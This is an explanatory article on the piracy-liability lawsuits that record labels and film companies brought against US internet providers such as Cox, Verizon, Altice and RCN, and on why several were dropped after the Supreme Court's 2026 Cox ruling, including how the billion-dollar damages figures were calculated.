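# The piracy lawsuits that record labels and filmmakers dropped against US internet providers after Cox v. Sony

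## How copyright owners came to sue internet providers

In April 2026, film companies and record labels dropped three lawsuits against American internet providers. Twenty-seven film companies ended their suit against RCN on April 21 with a *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), a joint filing that bars them from bringing the same claims again. A day later, the labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice USA (now Optimum). They had sought $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Altice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled 9-0 for another provider, Cox Communications. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' piracy because it had neither induced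 the piracy nor offered a service tailored to it.

### How a shared song becomes a notice

The file sharing behind these suits runs mostly over BitTorrent, a set of rules that home computers use to exchange files directly, with no central server holding the files. A subscriber who wants a song first downloads a torrent file from a website that indexes them. The torrent file contains only a description of the song file and the information a computer needs to reach a tracker, a server that keeps a list of the computers ("peers") now sharing the song. The subscriber's software then collects pieces of the song from many peers at once and starts sending pieces to others before the whole song has arrived, so people who think they are only downloading are usually distributing as well.

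Anyone can join such an exchange, including a firm that works for the rights holders. District Judge Liam O'Grady (2015) described the method of one such firm, Rightscorp, in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC et al v. Cox Enterprises, Inc*. Rightscorp's software searched the index sites for torrents that appeared to contain a client's works, got a list of peers from the tracker, and contacted each peer to check whether it had the files. If it did, the software logged the date and time, the peer's IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), the port, the name of the work and the torrent's hash value, a kind of digital fingerprint. Rightscorp then sent an infringement notice to the provider for that address.

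The notice lists the copyright owner, the work, the IP address and a time stamp. The sender also states, under penalty of perjury, that it is an authorized agent and that the notice is accurate. The sender cannot name the subscriber. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) that only the provider can match the address to a customer. Even that match identifies only the account holder, who may not be the person who shared the song.

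Infringement notices are allegations, and some rest on weaker evidence than others. Rightscorp admitted to O'Grady's court that from December 2014 it sent notices when a peer offered as little as 10 percent of a torrent's contents. A torrent can hold hundreds of files, so the peer might not have had any of the song named in the notice. Rightscorp said it had required 100 percent before then, but Cox disputed this. The plaintiffs also had stronger evidence. According to them, Rightscorp had downloaded more than 100,000 complete music files from Cox's subscribers.

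### Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement

Someone who copies or distributes a copyrighted work without permission, such as a subscriber who shares an album over BitTorrent, is a direct infringer. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, but judges developed two forms of that liability from older common-law principles.

In 2005, the Supreme Court summarized contributory infringement as inducing or encouraging someone else's direct infringement. Lower courts had long applied a wider test, which required only knowing of the infringement and materially contributing to it. The National Music Publishers' Association and three other music trade groups traced the history of that test in an October 2025 brief to the Supreme Court. In one of their examples, vendors sold counterfeit recordings at a swap meet. An appeals court had "little difficulty"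 finding that the operator materially contributed to the infringement by supplying the space, parking, plumbing and customers.

A person or company commits vicarious infringement by profiting directly from someone else's infringement while declining to use a right to stop it, even without knowing about it. The standard example is a dance hall owner who hires a band that plays songs without a license. Customers pay the owner to come and dance, and he could have told the band what not to play, so he is liable even if he never asked what it would play.

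Rights holders compared the internet provider to the swap-meet operator, because it supplied the connection, learned from notices what certain customers were doing with it, and kept supplying it. But a provider has much less to do with the copying than a market operator has with the stalls. The Fourth Circuit noted that Cox made no BitTorrent software, stored no infringing files on its servers and did not control what subscribers kept on their own computers. The central dispute for the next decade was how much this limited involvement should matter, and until 2026 the lower courts mostly gave it little weight.

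### The safe harbor and its price

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 contains several safe harbors, which protect online companies from damages for their users' infringement. The safe harbor relevant to these lawsuits, 17 U.S.C. 512(a), covers providers that only carry traffic, not those that store or host it.

Under section 512(i), a provider gets this protection only if it has adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers' subscriptions "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not define any of these phrases, or specify how many notices make someone a repeat infringer or how soon the provider must then disconnect them.

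A provider that fails the condition is not automatically liable, because the rights holder must still prove contributory or vicarious infringement. But the provider loses the safe harbor, which largely protects against damages, and has to fight the claim on the merits. That is why the suits detail at such length how many customers a provider disconnected, and why the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted its internal emails.

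### From file sharers to providers

The labels first sued the file-sharing services, beginning with Napster, and mostly won. Later networks had no central server to shut down, so the industry turned to the people using them. The National Music Publishers' Association and other trade groups say this campaign began in 2004 and that rights holders contacted thousands of prolific infringers, most of whom settled before anyone filed a suit. The groups also say that public awareness that online piracy was illegal had risen from 25–30 percent to 70 percent by 2008, but that piracy continued.

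The labels then began sending notices to providers in bulk. Cox capped the number it accepted from the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade group, at 200 a day, later raising the cap to 400 and then 600. By the industry's count, this left thousands of infringements a day unaddressed. In 2011, after years of negotiation, a group of providers and rights holders agreed on the Copyright Alert System, under which a subscriber could receive up to six alerts. The first two were educational, the next two required the subscriber to acknowledge them, and the last two brought a penalty such as slower service or a temporary suspension. The system prescribed nothing for a subscriber who kept infringing after the sixth alert. The music companies decided that it had not curbed piracy enough and left in 2015, and the film industry followed.

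The trade groups, whose members include some of the labels suing Cox, present the lawsuits as a last resort after all this had failed. Their chronology is slightly oversimplified. The music publisher BMG brought the first such suit in November 2014, before the music industry had left the alert scheme, and sued Cox, which had taken part in the early talks but never joined. Still, the broad outline is sound. TorrentFreak's *Billion Dollar Music Piracy Lawsuit Against Optimum is Over, Permanently*, from a news site that follows piracy litigation and has no stake in the industry's case, gives much the same account, in which the labels targeted platforms, then users, then tried cooperating with providers, and found each approach insufficient.

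### BMG v. Cox

On paper, Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. Its system ignored the first notice about a subscriber and answered the next six with warning emails. The eighth and ninth confined the subscriber to a dismissible warning page. After further notices, the subscriber had to phone a technician to restore service, and Cox considered termination only at the thirteenth. The count reset every six months. Cox never counted Rightscorp's notices because they contained offers to settle for twenty or thirty dollars, and it refused to process notices with such offers. From 2011 it deleted Rightscorp's emails unread, including millions of notices sent on BMG's behalf.

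Cox argued that it met the safe-harbor condition anyway, because "repeat infringer" meant only someone a court had found liable more than once. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that an infringer, in ordinary usage and elsewhere in the Copyright Act, is anyone who infringes, with or without a judgment. Congressional committees had also written in 1998 that people who repeatedly abuse their access should face a "realistic threat" of losing it, and a threat limited to people who had already lost in court would hardly deter anyone.

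Cox's treatment of infringing customers settled the argument. In the court's opinion, Judge Diana Gribbon Motz (2018) quoted a Cox executive who told his team to reactivate terminated customers and called this "an unwritten semi-policy". Until September 2012, Cox cut off about 15 subscribers a month and restored every one it had terminated for infringement. Then it stopped restoring them, but nearly stopped terminating them too. Over the next two years or so, it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions to alleged infringers and terminated 21 customers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth. A manager wrote that one subscriber on a final warning "pays us over $400/month", and ordered another suspension instead of termination.

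The jury had found Cox liable for willful contributory infringement, but not vicarious infringement, and awarded $25 million in a verdict that TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Throws Out $25 Million Piracy Verdict Against Cox* dates to December 2015. In February 2018 the Fourth Circuit set the verdict aside over errors in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial, but it left Cox outside the safe harbor. The parties then settled for what TorrentFreak describes only as a substantial sum.

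The safe-harbor ruling probably helped other rights holders more than the verdict would have. They now had an appellate decision that a provider could lose its protection by failing to act on accusations of infringement, even if no court had ruled on whether the subscribers infringed. The decision did not set a number of strikes after which providers had to cut off a subscriber. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) observed at the time that the judges did not criticize a thirteen-strike policy in itself and stressed that providers need flexibility. They faulted Cox for not following its own rules.

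### Verdicts and settlements

By then the major labels were already suing Grande, a Texas provider, and they sued Cox themselves in 2018. Suits against RCN, Charter, Frontier, Altice and Verizon followed, while a group of independent film companies brought a parallel series.

Three of the suits reached a jury verdict, and the plaintiffs won all three. BMG won $25 million first. In 2019 the labels won $1 billion from Cox for more than 10,000 works (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*), and they later won about $47 million from Grande. None of the three awards survived. The appeals court threw out the $1 billion award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which the Supreme Court reversed in 2026. The Supreme Court also vacated the appeals court's judgment against Grande and sent that case back.

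Most of the other suits that ended before 2026 ended in private settlements. BMG, Universal and the publisher Concord sued Altice in December 2022, a year before Warner and Sony brought the suit that the labels dropped in April 2026. The joint dismissal of the 2022 suit gave no reason, but Altice's securities filings later showed that the two sides had settled on July 1, 2024, for an undisclosed amount. The film companies dropped their suit against Grande in 2023 with no settlement agreement, according to TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers Drop Piracy Lawsuit Against Texas Internet Provider*, and each side paid its own costs.

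The Frontier settlement is the most telling of the group because it came so late. The labels sued in 2021, a few months after Frontier emerged from bankruptcy, and accused it of receiving over 20,000 notices without disconnecting repeat infringers. They asked for up to $150,000 for each of 2,856 works, or as much as $428 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright suit with Frontier Communications after years-long battle* reports that the parties settled on May 28, 2025, on undisclosed terms. Brodkin's *ISP settles with record labels that demanded mass termination of Internet users* (2025) reports that the film companies had settled with Frontier the month before, just ahead of a trial. By then Cox had asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, and the Court had invited the federal government's views. Frontier could have tried to wait, but it probably chose to settle because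 it faced nine-figure damages and juries had sided with the plaintiffs each time.

Some of the lawsuits continued after April 2026. The film companies' suit against the provider WideOpenWest (WOW!) was still pending then, and TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers and ISP WOW! Settle Piracy Liability Lawsuit Before Trial* reports that it later settled. Two of the labels' cases were also still pending in September, when Ernesto Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* described RCN's attempt to end one of them. The main cases are listed below in order of filing, with their status that month.

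| Plaintiffs | Provider | Federal district court | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMG | Cox | Virginia (Eastern) | 2014 | $25 million verdict, 2015; new trial ordered, 2018; settled |
| Major labels | Grande | Texas (Western) | 2017 | Verdict of about $47 million; Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment, April 2026; formally open |
| Major labels and publishers | Cox | Virginia (Eastern) | 2018 | $1 billion verdict, 2019; Supreme Court ruled for Cox, March 2026 |
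| Major labels | RCN | New Jersey | 2019 | Pending |
| Major labels | Frontier | New York (Southern) | 2021 | Settled, May 2025 |
| Film companies | RCN | New Jersey | 2021 | Dismissed with prejudice, April 2026 |
| Film companies | WOW! | Colorado | 2021 | Settled, 2026 |
| BMG, Universal, Concord | Altice | Texas (Eastern) | 2022 | Settled, July 2024 |
| Warner, Sony and affiliates | Altice | Texas (Eastern) | 2023 | Dismissed with prejudice, April 2026 |
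| Major labels and ABKCO | Verizon | New York (Southern) | 2024 | Dismissed with prejudice, April 2026 |

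## The record labels' suits against Verizon and Altice

Warner, Sony and their affiliated labels and publishers sued Altice in Texas on December 7, 2023. Universal, Warner, Sony and the smaller company ABKCO sued Verizon in New York on July 12, 2024. The same law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, represented the plaintiffs in both suits, and the two complaints share whole paragraphs. In both, the plaintiffs argued that a provider that had received several piracy notices about a customer and kept the customer connected was liable for what the customer pirated next. The labels had won their 2019 verdict against Cox on the same theory.

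Each complaint had two counts, one for contributory and one for vicarious infringement. The plaintiffs asked for a declaration that the provider had willfully infringed, plus damages, interest and legal fees. They did not ask either court to order the provider to disconnect anyone.

### What the labels alleged against Verizon

In their *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2024), the labels alleged that they had sent Verizon more than 340,000 infringement notices since February 2020. The Recording Industry Association of America had hired a monitoring firm, OpSec, to produce the notices. OpSec's software connected to Verizon subscribers over BitTorrent. The labels said it confirmed each time that the subscriber was online, running a file-sharing program, and distributing a file whose hash value matched a known infringing copy. As described, this check was stricter than Rightscorp's, which could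 produce a notice when a peer had a tenth of a torrent, but no jury in the Verizon case evaluated it.

The notices were concentrated on a fairly small number of customers. Thousands of subscribers drew 20 or more notices, and over 500 drew at least 100. Those 500 must account for at least 50,000 notices, or about one in seven. The labels' worst example was an IP address that drew 4,450 notices on 659 days between March 2021 and August 2023. Two other addresses drew 2,703 and 2,068.

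The labels described each of these addresses as one subscriber, but they could not have verified this from outside Verizon because providers often reassign addresses. Still, notices about one address on 659 days are hard to attribute to chance, and Verizon could have looked up who was using it.

The labels sought damages only for infringement after Verizon had received multiple notices about the subscriber responsible. This excluded subscribers whom OpSec had caught only once, and made the case depend almost entirely on what Verizon knew and how it responded.

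Verizon had two channels for infringement notices, and the labels called both illusory. One was an "Anti-Piracy Cooperation Program", in which Verizon looked up the IP address and forwarded the notice to the customer. The labels said that rights holders who joined had to pay for these automated steps, waive their copyright claims, indemnify Verizon and keep the terms secret, and that Verizon still limited how many notices it would forward. The other was a dedicated email address. The labels alleged that Verizon did not forward notices sent there or track how many concerned each subscriber.

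The allegation that Verizon never matched notices to accounts is somewhat inconsistent with the labels' claim that it knew which subscribers were repeat infringers, because without matching them it would not have had actual knowledge. The labels addressed this by accusing Verizon of willful blindness, which courts generally treat as equivalent to knowledge.

The vicarious claim depended on Verizon's control over the infringement and its profit from it. To show control, the labels cited Verizon's customer agreement, which included a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", the same phrase used in the DMCA. They also said that Verizon already policed its network for spam. To show profit, they argued that heavy file sharers buy faster and more expensive plans, and that Verizon's leniency attracted them. They quoted marketing in which Verizon promised that a film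 would download before the popcorn was ready and recommended its upload speeds for "sharing large files". But these are ordinary claims about speed, which would appeal just as much to someone who works from home.

The complaint is strongest on the notices and weakest on Verizon's motives. The labels wrote that Verizon "undoubtedly" recognized that it would lose revenue by terminating infringers and "undoubtedly" cut off customers who did not pay. Both claims are plausible, but they are inferences, because when the labels sued they had no internal emails like the ones that had damaged Cox.

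### The suit against Altice and the one before it

The numbers in the Altice case were smaller. In their *Plaintiffs' Original Complaint* (2023), Warner, Sony and the others alleged that Altice, which had nearly 5 million customers in 21 states, received over 70,000 notices between February 2020 and November 2023. OpSec again did the monitoring. Of the addresses the plaintiffs singled out, the most frequently reported drew 926 notices on 194 days in the first seven months of 2022.

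This time the plaintiffs also included music publishers. A recorded song usually involves two copyrights, one in the recording, which a label generally owns, and one in the underlying composition, which a publisher generally owns. The labels had sent the notices, but the publishers claimed damages for the compositions that subscribers copied along with the recordings.

The claims also covered different periods. The Copyright Act gives a rights holder three years to sue, so the Altice plaintiffs claimed only for December 2020 to December 2023. Verizon had signed a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit while the parties talk, so the labels could sue it over older infringements.

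The accusation of inaction against Altice was less stark than the one against Verizon. The plaintiffs wrote that Altice "did nothing" but allowed that it might have forwarded some of their notices to subscribers. They argued that none of those subscribers had sent a counter-notice to dispute the claims. This is weak evidence of guilt, since a customer who gets a warning and keeps the service has little reason to write back.

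The labels' advertising evidence against Altice was somewhat stronger than their advertising evidence against Verizon. A commercial for Suddenlink, a brand Altice had acquired, was aimed at people who download songs and promised them a hundred albums in the time a competitor needed for one. The commercial was specifically about music, although people also buy music by download.

Much of the complaint explained why the case belonged in the Eastern District of Texas, since Altice had its headquarters in New York. The plaintiffs described subscribers in Tyler, Athens and Jacksonville, and counted more than 100 infringing subscribers in 48 towns and cities in the district. They also had reason to prefer that court because one of its judges had recently let a very similar case against Altice go ahead.

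That was the suit that BMG, Universal and Concord had brought in December 2022. Both it and the later suit were against Altice in the same court, made the same kind of claim and put more than $1 billion at stake, but the plaintiffs were different companies suing over their own catalogs. In May 2023, Judge Rodney Gilstrap refused Altice's request to dismiss the first suit, according to Law360's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC et al v. Altice USA, Inc*. He found enough at that stage to support the claim of contributory infringement. Warner and Sony cited his ruling in their complaint seven months later.

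The two sides in the first suit then fought over evidence for about a year. TorrentFreak reports that OpSec had to hand over 23,693 files of source code and more than a million pages of documents. Altice also tried and failed to question the chief executives of BMG and Concord under oath. The parties settled in July 2024 and then filed a *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, which Music Business Worldwide (2024) dates to August 14. Altice recorded the settlement amount in its accounts as of June 30. The labels sued Verizon eleven days after the settlement.

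### How the two providers defended themselves

On September 5, 2024, Verizon asked the New York court to dismiss the case. A motion to dismiss comes before the parties have exchanged evidence. The judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, and the defendant argues that they still do not amount to a violation of the law.

Verizon built its argument on the labels' own accusation that it ignored infringement notices. According to TorrentFreak's *Verizon Asks Court to Dismiss Music Labels' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, Verizon argued that someone who ignores emails has done nothing, and so has not contributed to an infringement. In the passages TorrentFreak quotes, Verizon wrote that it "allegedly did nothing", which is the usual way to argue from a complaint without conceding it. TorrentFreak nevertheless presents the argument as an admission that Verizon ignored the notices.

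The labels had described the same conduct as the act of continuing to provide service to known infringers. Verizon called that "wordplay". Bloomberg Law's *Verizon Pushes to Dismiss Copyright Suit Over Music Downloads* (2024) quotes Verizon's argument that liability requires "culpable action, not passive inaction". Each description has some basis. Verizon did more than stand by, since it carried these customers' traffic and billed them every month. But it did the same for every other customer, and the notices did not lead it to do anything new.

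Verizon cited *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a Supreme Court decision from May 2023. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack had sued Twitter and other platforms for failing to remove terrorist content. The Court held that this failure did not make the companies liable for aiding and abetting terrorism, because they had not consciously and culpably taken part in it. Verizon said the same principle protected a communications provider that declined to cut off wrongdoers.

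The comparison with *Twitter* has limits, because the relatives could not closely tie the attack to anything the platforms had done, while the labels could point to particular IP addresses, works and dates, and to copying over Verizon's own network. *Twitter* also concerned an antiterrorism statute, so a court could have decided that copyright law had developed a different rule. Verizon replied that both rules came from the same common-law principles, and that courts had misread those principles in earlier decisions against providers.

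Verizon had to argue against those decisions because almost all of them favored the labels. It wrote that the labels had sued "because the same playbook has worked against others", according to MediaPost's *Verizon Battles Record Labels Over File-Sharing By Subscribers*. It argued that the rulings against other providers "were wrong then and are even less persuasive now". Verizon also told the judge that her court would be the first district court to consider the question since *Twitter*.

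In response to the vicarious claim, Verizon said that it had neither controlled the infringing subscribers nor profited from what they did. A recent Fourth Circuit ruling supported the second point by holding that Cox's interest in subscription revenue did not mean that it profited from piracy.

There is no reported ruling on Verizon's motion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox eighteen months after the motion. *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues* (Complete Music Update, 2026) noted that the decision left the labels with little of their case against Verizon.

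Altice said in a securities filing, which TorrentFreak quotes, that it was contesting liability in the Warner and Sony case and that the DMCA safe harbor could "preclude or limit" damages on some or all of the claims. Cox's safe harbor defense had failed in 2018 because Cox had not carried out its own termination policy.

Verizon would have had particular trouble with the safe harbor because it would have had to prove that it had carried out a termination policy. The more notices it had ignored, the harder that would have been to prove, although ignoring them would also have supported its argument that it had only been passive. Altice may have acted on some notices, which would have given it a better chance at the safe harbor but weakened any argument that it had been passive.

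### Where the $2.6 billion and $1.6 billion came from

In both complaints, the plaintiffs asked for damages "up to the maximum provided by law" without giving a total. The figures in the billions come from multiplying that maximum by the number of works they listed.

A rights holder who wins an infringement case can choose either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, both of which it has to prove, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Under 17 U.S.C. 504(c), the jury or judge sets statutory damages for each infringed work, normally between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To show willfulness, the labels stressed in both complaints that the provider had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices.

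The list attached to the Verizon complaint ran to 408 pages, according to Piracy Monitor. It had 17,335 works on it, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels' $2B+ copyright lawsuit against Verizon jointly dismissed*. The maximum was therefore:

17,335 × $150,000 = $2,600,250,000

For Altice, Music Business Worldwide's *Major labels and ISP Altice seek more time* (2026) gives more than 6,700 recordings and 4,000 compositions:

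(6,700 + 4,000) × $150,000 = $1,605,000,000

Both calculations assume a separate award for every item on the list. A defendant could have disputed this, for instance where the list included both a recording and its underlying composition, or many tracks from one album, which became an issue in the Grande case. The total could also have risen, because the plaintiffs called their lists "illustrative and non-exhaustive".

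They also assume that a jury would award the maximum, and the two juries that had decided such cases for the major labels did not. The Cox jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $99,830 each, which is two-thirds of the maximum. The Grande jury awarded $46.8 million for 1,403 recordings, or about $33,300 each, less than a quarter of it. Even the Grande figure is above $30,000, so it was possible only because the jury found the infringement willful. Applying those rates and the statutory limits to the works listed against Verizon and Altice gives a very wide range:

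| Award per work | Verizon (17,335 works) | Altice (about 10,700 works) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $13 million | $8 million |
| $30,000, the maximum without willfulness | $520 million | $321 million |
| About $33,300, as in Grande | About $580 million | About $360 million |
| About $99,830, as in Cox | $1.73 billion | $1.07 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

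If the labels had won at trial, an award at a rate between those in Grande and Cox would have been a better guess than the headline figure. It would still have been little more than a guess, because there were only two such verdicts, one rate was three times the other, and neither award survived.

None of these sums measures what the labels lost. Statutory damages depend on the number of works and hardly at all on how often people copied them. The maximum is the same for a song that one subscriber shared for an afternoon as for one that hundreds of subscribers shared for years. Verizon received nearly five times as many notices as Altice, but its maximum exposure was only about 1.6 times as high. That exposure comes to around $7,600 per notice for Verizon and $23,000 per notice for Altice. Notices record only the sharing that OpSec observed, so the real amount of copying was surely greater,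 but it would have to be enormously greater for the labels' losses to reach these sums. If a track sells for about a dollar, a loss of $150,000 per work means 150,000 lost sales for each of the 17,335 works on the list.

The labels' actual losses would have been very hard to prove, because the labels would have had to estimate how many people got each song from a Verizon subscriber and how many of those people would otherwise have paid for it. Statutory damages exist partly to spare rights holders from having to prove their losses and partly to deter infringement, and a low award might not deter a company as large as Verizon. Its revenue in 2023 was over $130 billion, so even the full $2.6 billion would have been about 2 percent of one year's sales. Piracy Monitor mistook that revenue figure for the labels' estimate of the value of the stolen music, but the labels made no such estimate in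 their complaint.

The maximum measured the risk each provider took by going to trial. The amount per work was largely up to the jury, and there were thousands of works, so a modest shift in the jury's opinion of the company could change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From the pause to the dismissals

The Altice case was close to trial in the summer of 2025. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal, Altice and the plaintiffs jointly asked the Texas court to wait for the outcome. The court agreed on July 15, according to Communications Daily's *Court OKs Stay of Altice Music Piracy Suit* (2025). Music Business Worldwide dates the pause to August, when the court cancelled jury selection, but the July order had already postponed the trial.

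*Music Cos. Drop Verizon Copyright Suit After Cox Decision* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the New York court also paused the Verizon case. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon* dates this pause to 2025 as well. The Verizon case was at a much earlier stage than the Altice case. The filing that ended it was the 55th document on the docket, while the corresponding Altice filing was the 334th.

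While they waited, Verizon and Altice joined five other companies in the *Brief of Altice USA, Inc* (2025), which urged the Supreme Court to rule for Cox. They filed it on September 5, 2025, a year after Verizon's motion to dismiss. The five others included Frontier, which had settled with the labels that May.

The Supreme Court decided the Cox case on March 25, 2026. The order pausing the Altice case gave the parties 14 days after that decision, until April 8, to report back. Their lawyers conferred on April 2. On April 6, they asked in a *Joint Motion for Extension of Time to File Status Report* (2026) for two more weeks to analyze the decision and consult their clients. The same day, the Supreme Court vacated the judgment against Grande, which gave the labels a second sign of how far the Cox ruling reached.

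On April 22, the new deadline, the parties ended the case instead of reporting on it. In New York, the labels and Verizon filed a *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)* (2026). In Texas, the plaintiffs and Altice filed a stipulation with the same title and terms. Each dismissed all claims with prejudice and left each side to pay its own costs and legal fees. Neither mentions a settlement, although Broadband Breakfast described both cases as settled.

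The judge in the Verizon case acted on the stipulation on April 24. The Texas court had not formally closed the Altice case by April 28, when Broadband Breakfast published its report. The delay probably made no practical difference. Under the federal rule that both filings cite, a stipulation signed by all the parties ends a lawsuit without a judge's order, so both suits effectively ended on April 22.

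## The filmmakers' suits against RCN and other providers

The RCN suit was one of at least nine that independent film companies brought against internet providers from 2021 on. The plaintiffs were a shifting group centered on two producers, Millennium Media and Voltage Pictures. Their films include *The Hitman's Wife's Bodyguard*, *London Has Fallen*, *Rambo V* and *Dallas Buyers Club*. None of the nine suits reached a verdict.

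| Provider | Federal district court | Filed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOW! | Colorado | July 2021 | Dismissed with prejudice, May 2026 |
| RCN | New Jersey | August 2021 | Dismissed with prejudice, April 2026 |
| Grande | Texas (Western) | 2021 | Dropped, October 2023 |
| Frontier | New York (Southern) | 2021 | Settled, April 2025 |
| Earthlink | Georgia | June 2022 | Tentative settlement, September 2022 |
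| AT&T | Texas (Northern) | September 2022 | Withdrawn without prejudice, September 2022 |
| Verizon | New York (Southern) | September 2022 | Withdrawn without prejudice, September 2022 |
| Comcast | Pennsylvania | September 2022 | Withdrawn without prejudice, September 2022 |
| RCN (suit by Screen Media) | New Jersey | December 2023 | Dismissed, 2024 |

### What the filmmakers wanted

The filmmakers borrowed the labels' theory of liability but had far fewer works to sue over. The RCN complaint covered 32 films, so the maximum damages for willful infringement were $4.8 million, compared with $2.6 billion in the labels' case against Verizon.

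The filmmakers also wanted court orders, which the labels had not sought against Verizon or Altice. *RCN hits out at "copyright troll" film producers* (Cooke, 2021) describes two such requests. One was for a three-strikes rule for disconnecting repeat infringers, and the other was for providers to block their customers from reaching foreign pirate sites such as The Pirate Bay, 1337x, YTS and RARBG. American courts had rarely ordered site blocking. The damages at stake were small by the standards of these cases, so the orders may have worried a large provider more.

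The filmmakers sent Earthlink similar demands before suing it. TorrentFreak's *Earthlink Reaches 'Tentative' Settlement with Filmmakers to End Piracy Liability Lawsuit* describes a 2020 letter that listed the IP addresses of more than 1,100 alleged infringers. The filmmakers offered to stay out of court if Earthlink terminated every account with more than six warnings, acted against repeat infringers in future, paid part of the damages and handed over the subscribers' details. Earthlink did not reply, and the filmmakers sued in June 2022. In September 2022, the two sides told the court they had reached a tentative settlement on private terms.

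Several of the film suits included a claim that the labels did not make in their complaints against Verizon and Altice. The DMCA prohibits tampering with "copyright management information", such as a film's title and the name of its owner, to help infringement. The filmmakers said that pirated copies had names like "YTS" or "RARBG" added to their titles, and that the providers were liable when subscribers shared those files. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation under 17 U.S.C. 1203. They depend on the number of violations, not the number of films, so a provider could have owed much more in a suit over a small catalog.

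RCN and WOW! both answered by calling the filmmakers "copyright trolls". RCN said they usually sued anonymous downloaders in the hope of quick settlements and gave up "at the slightest resistance". It also said others had persuasively accused Maverickeye, the monitoring firm behind the notices, of submitting declarations from experts who did not exist. No jury weighed these accusations in the RCN case. The charge of giving up easily does not fit that case very well, because the filmmakers kept it going for more than four and a half years.

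### The 2022 ruling in the RCN case

RCN asked the New Jersey court to dismiss the suit. On October 11, 2022, Judge Georgette Castner let most of it proceed, according to TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers' Repeat Infringer Lawsuit Against ISP RCN Can Move Forward*.

On contributory infringement, Castner found the filmmakers' more than 5,400 notices enough to infer that RCN knew of the infringement. The filmmakers also alleged that RCN kept serving the customers in question, which Castner accepted as conduct that encouraged or assisted infringement. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Cox*.

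The vicarious claim also survived. RCN had pointed out that it charged a flat fee and so earned the same whether or not a customer pirated. Castner found it plausible that the freedom to pirate without losing service attracted customers. She cited RCN's policies as evidence of control, because in them RCN reserved the right to remove or block files it suspected were illegal.

In *Another Rough Copyright Ruling for Internet Access Providers*, the law professor Eric Goldman objected to how Castner used RCN's own terms against it. He noted that the DMCA requires a provider to have a termination policy, yet Castner treated RCN's right to terminate accounts as a sign that it accepted responsibility for them. He also mocked the idea that advertising fast downloads showed that RCN wanted to profit from piracy. Both objections are reasonable, though Castner was only ruling on a motion to dismiss.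 Goldman acknowledged this and wondered whether evidence would change her view.

RCN did win dismissal of the filmmakers' separate claim for site blocking. Castner dismissed it because an injunction is a remedy, which a court can order only after the plaintiff proves that the defendant broke the law. The filmmakers could still ask for blocking if they won on infringement, but they never got that far.

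### Screen Media's separate suit

In 2023 the filmmakers tried to add 14 plaintiffs and 343 works to the RCN case. Nearly all of those works belonged to one distributor, Screen Media Ventures. Magistrate Judge Tonianne Bongiovanni let some of the other companies join but kept Screen Media out because its catalog would have made the case much larger and brought in two more piracy-tracking systems for RCN to examine.

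Screen Media then filed its own complaint, which Communications Litigation Today's *RCN 'Secondarily Liable' for 'Massive Piracy' of Screen Media's Works, Says Complaint* (2024) describes as similar to the existing one. The filmmakers had warned that a second suit would create more work for everyone than a single large one. According to TorrentFreak's *RCN Faces Another Multi-Million Dollar Piracy Lawsuit*, the new complaint listed 324 works, with potential damages of up to $48.6 million, ten times the maximum for the original 32 films. Screen Media also wanted RCN to terminate any subscriber who drew more than three notices in 72 hours, a harsh rule because someone who left a file-sharing program running over a weekend could break it before reading the first warning.

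The suit ended in 2024, possibly because Screen Media ran out of money. *In re: Subpoena to Reddit, Inc.* (2025), a Ninth Circuit order in a related appeal, lists a bankruptcy trustee among the parties, apparently in Screen Media's place.

### The attempts to identify Reddit users

To prove vicarious infringement, the filmmakers needed evidence that customers chose RCN because it tolerated piracy. They thought they had found some on Reddit, a discussion site where most people post anonymously. But a court may not accept a screenshot of an anonymous comment as evidence at trial, so the filmmakers wanted to identify the commenters.

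In January 2023 the filmmakers subpoenaed Reddit for the identities of nine users. Reddit identified one after notifying that user, and the filmmakers withdrew their request for another. On April 28, 2023, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in California refused to make Reddit identify the other seven, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech.

*In re Subpoena to: Reddit, Inc.* (2023), Beeler's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applies a four-part test for unmasking people who are not parties to a case. The request must be in good faith, the information must relate to a core claim or defense, the person's identity must be directly and materially relevant to that claim or defense, and the evidence must be unavailable from any other source. Beeler found that the filmmakers had not met the last two requirements.

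Four of the seven users had replied in a thread about Comcast, and the filmmakers admitted they did not know whether any of the four used RCN. Another user had written that RCN sometimes reset his modem remotely, and yet another had written that RCN could redirect customers' browsers. The filmmakers saw both comments as signs that RCN could control its subscribers, but they could have asked RCN about that directly.

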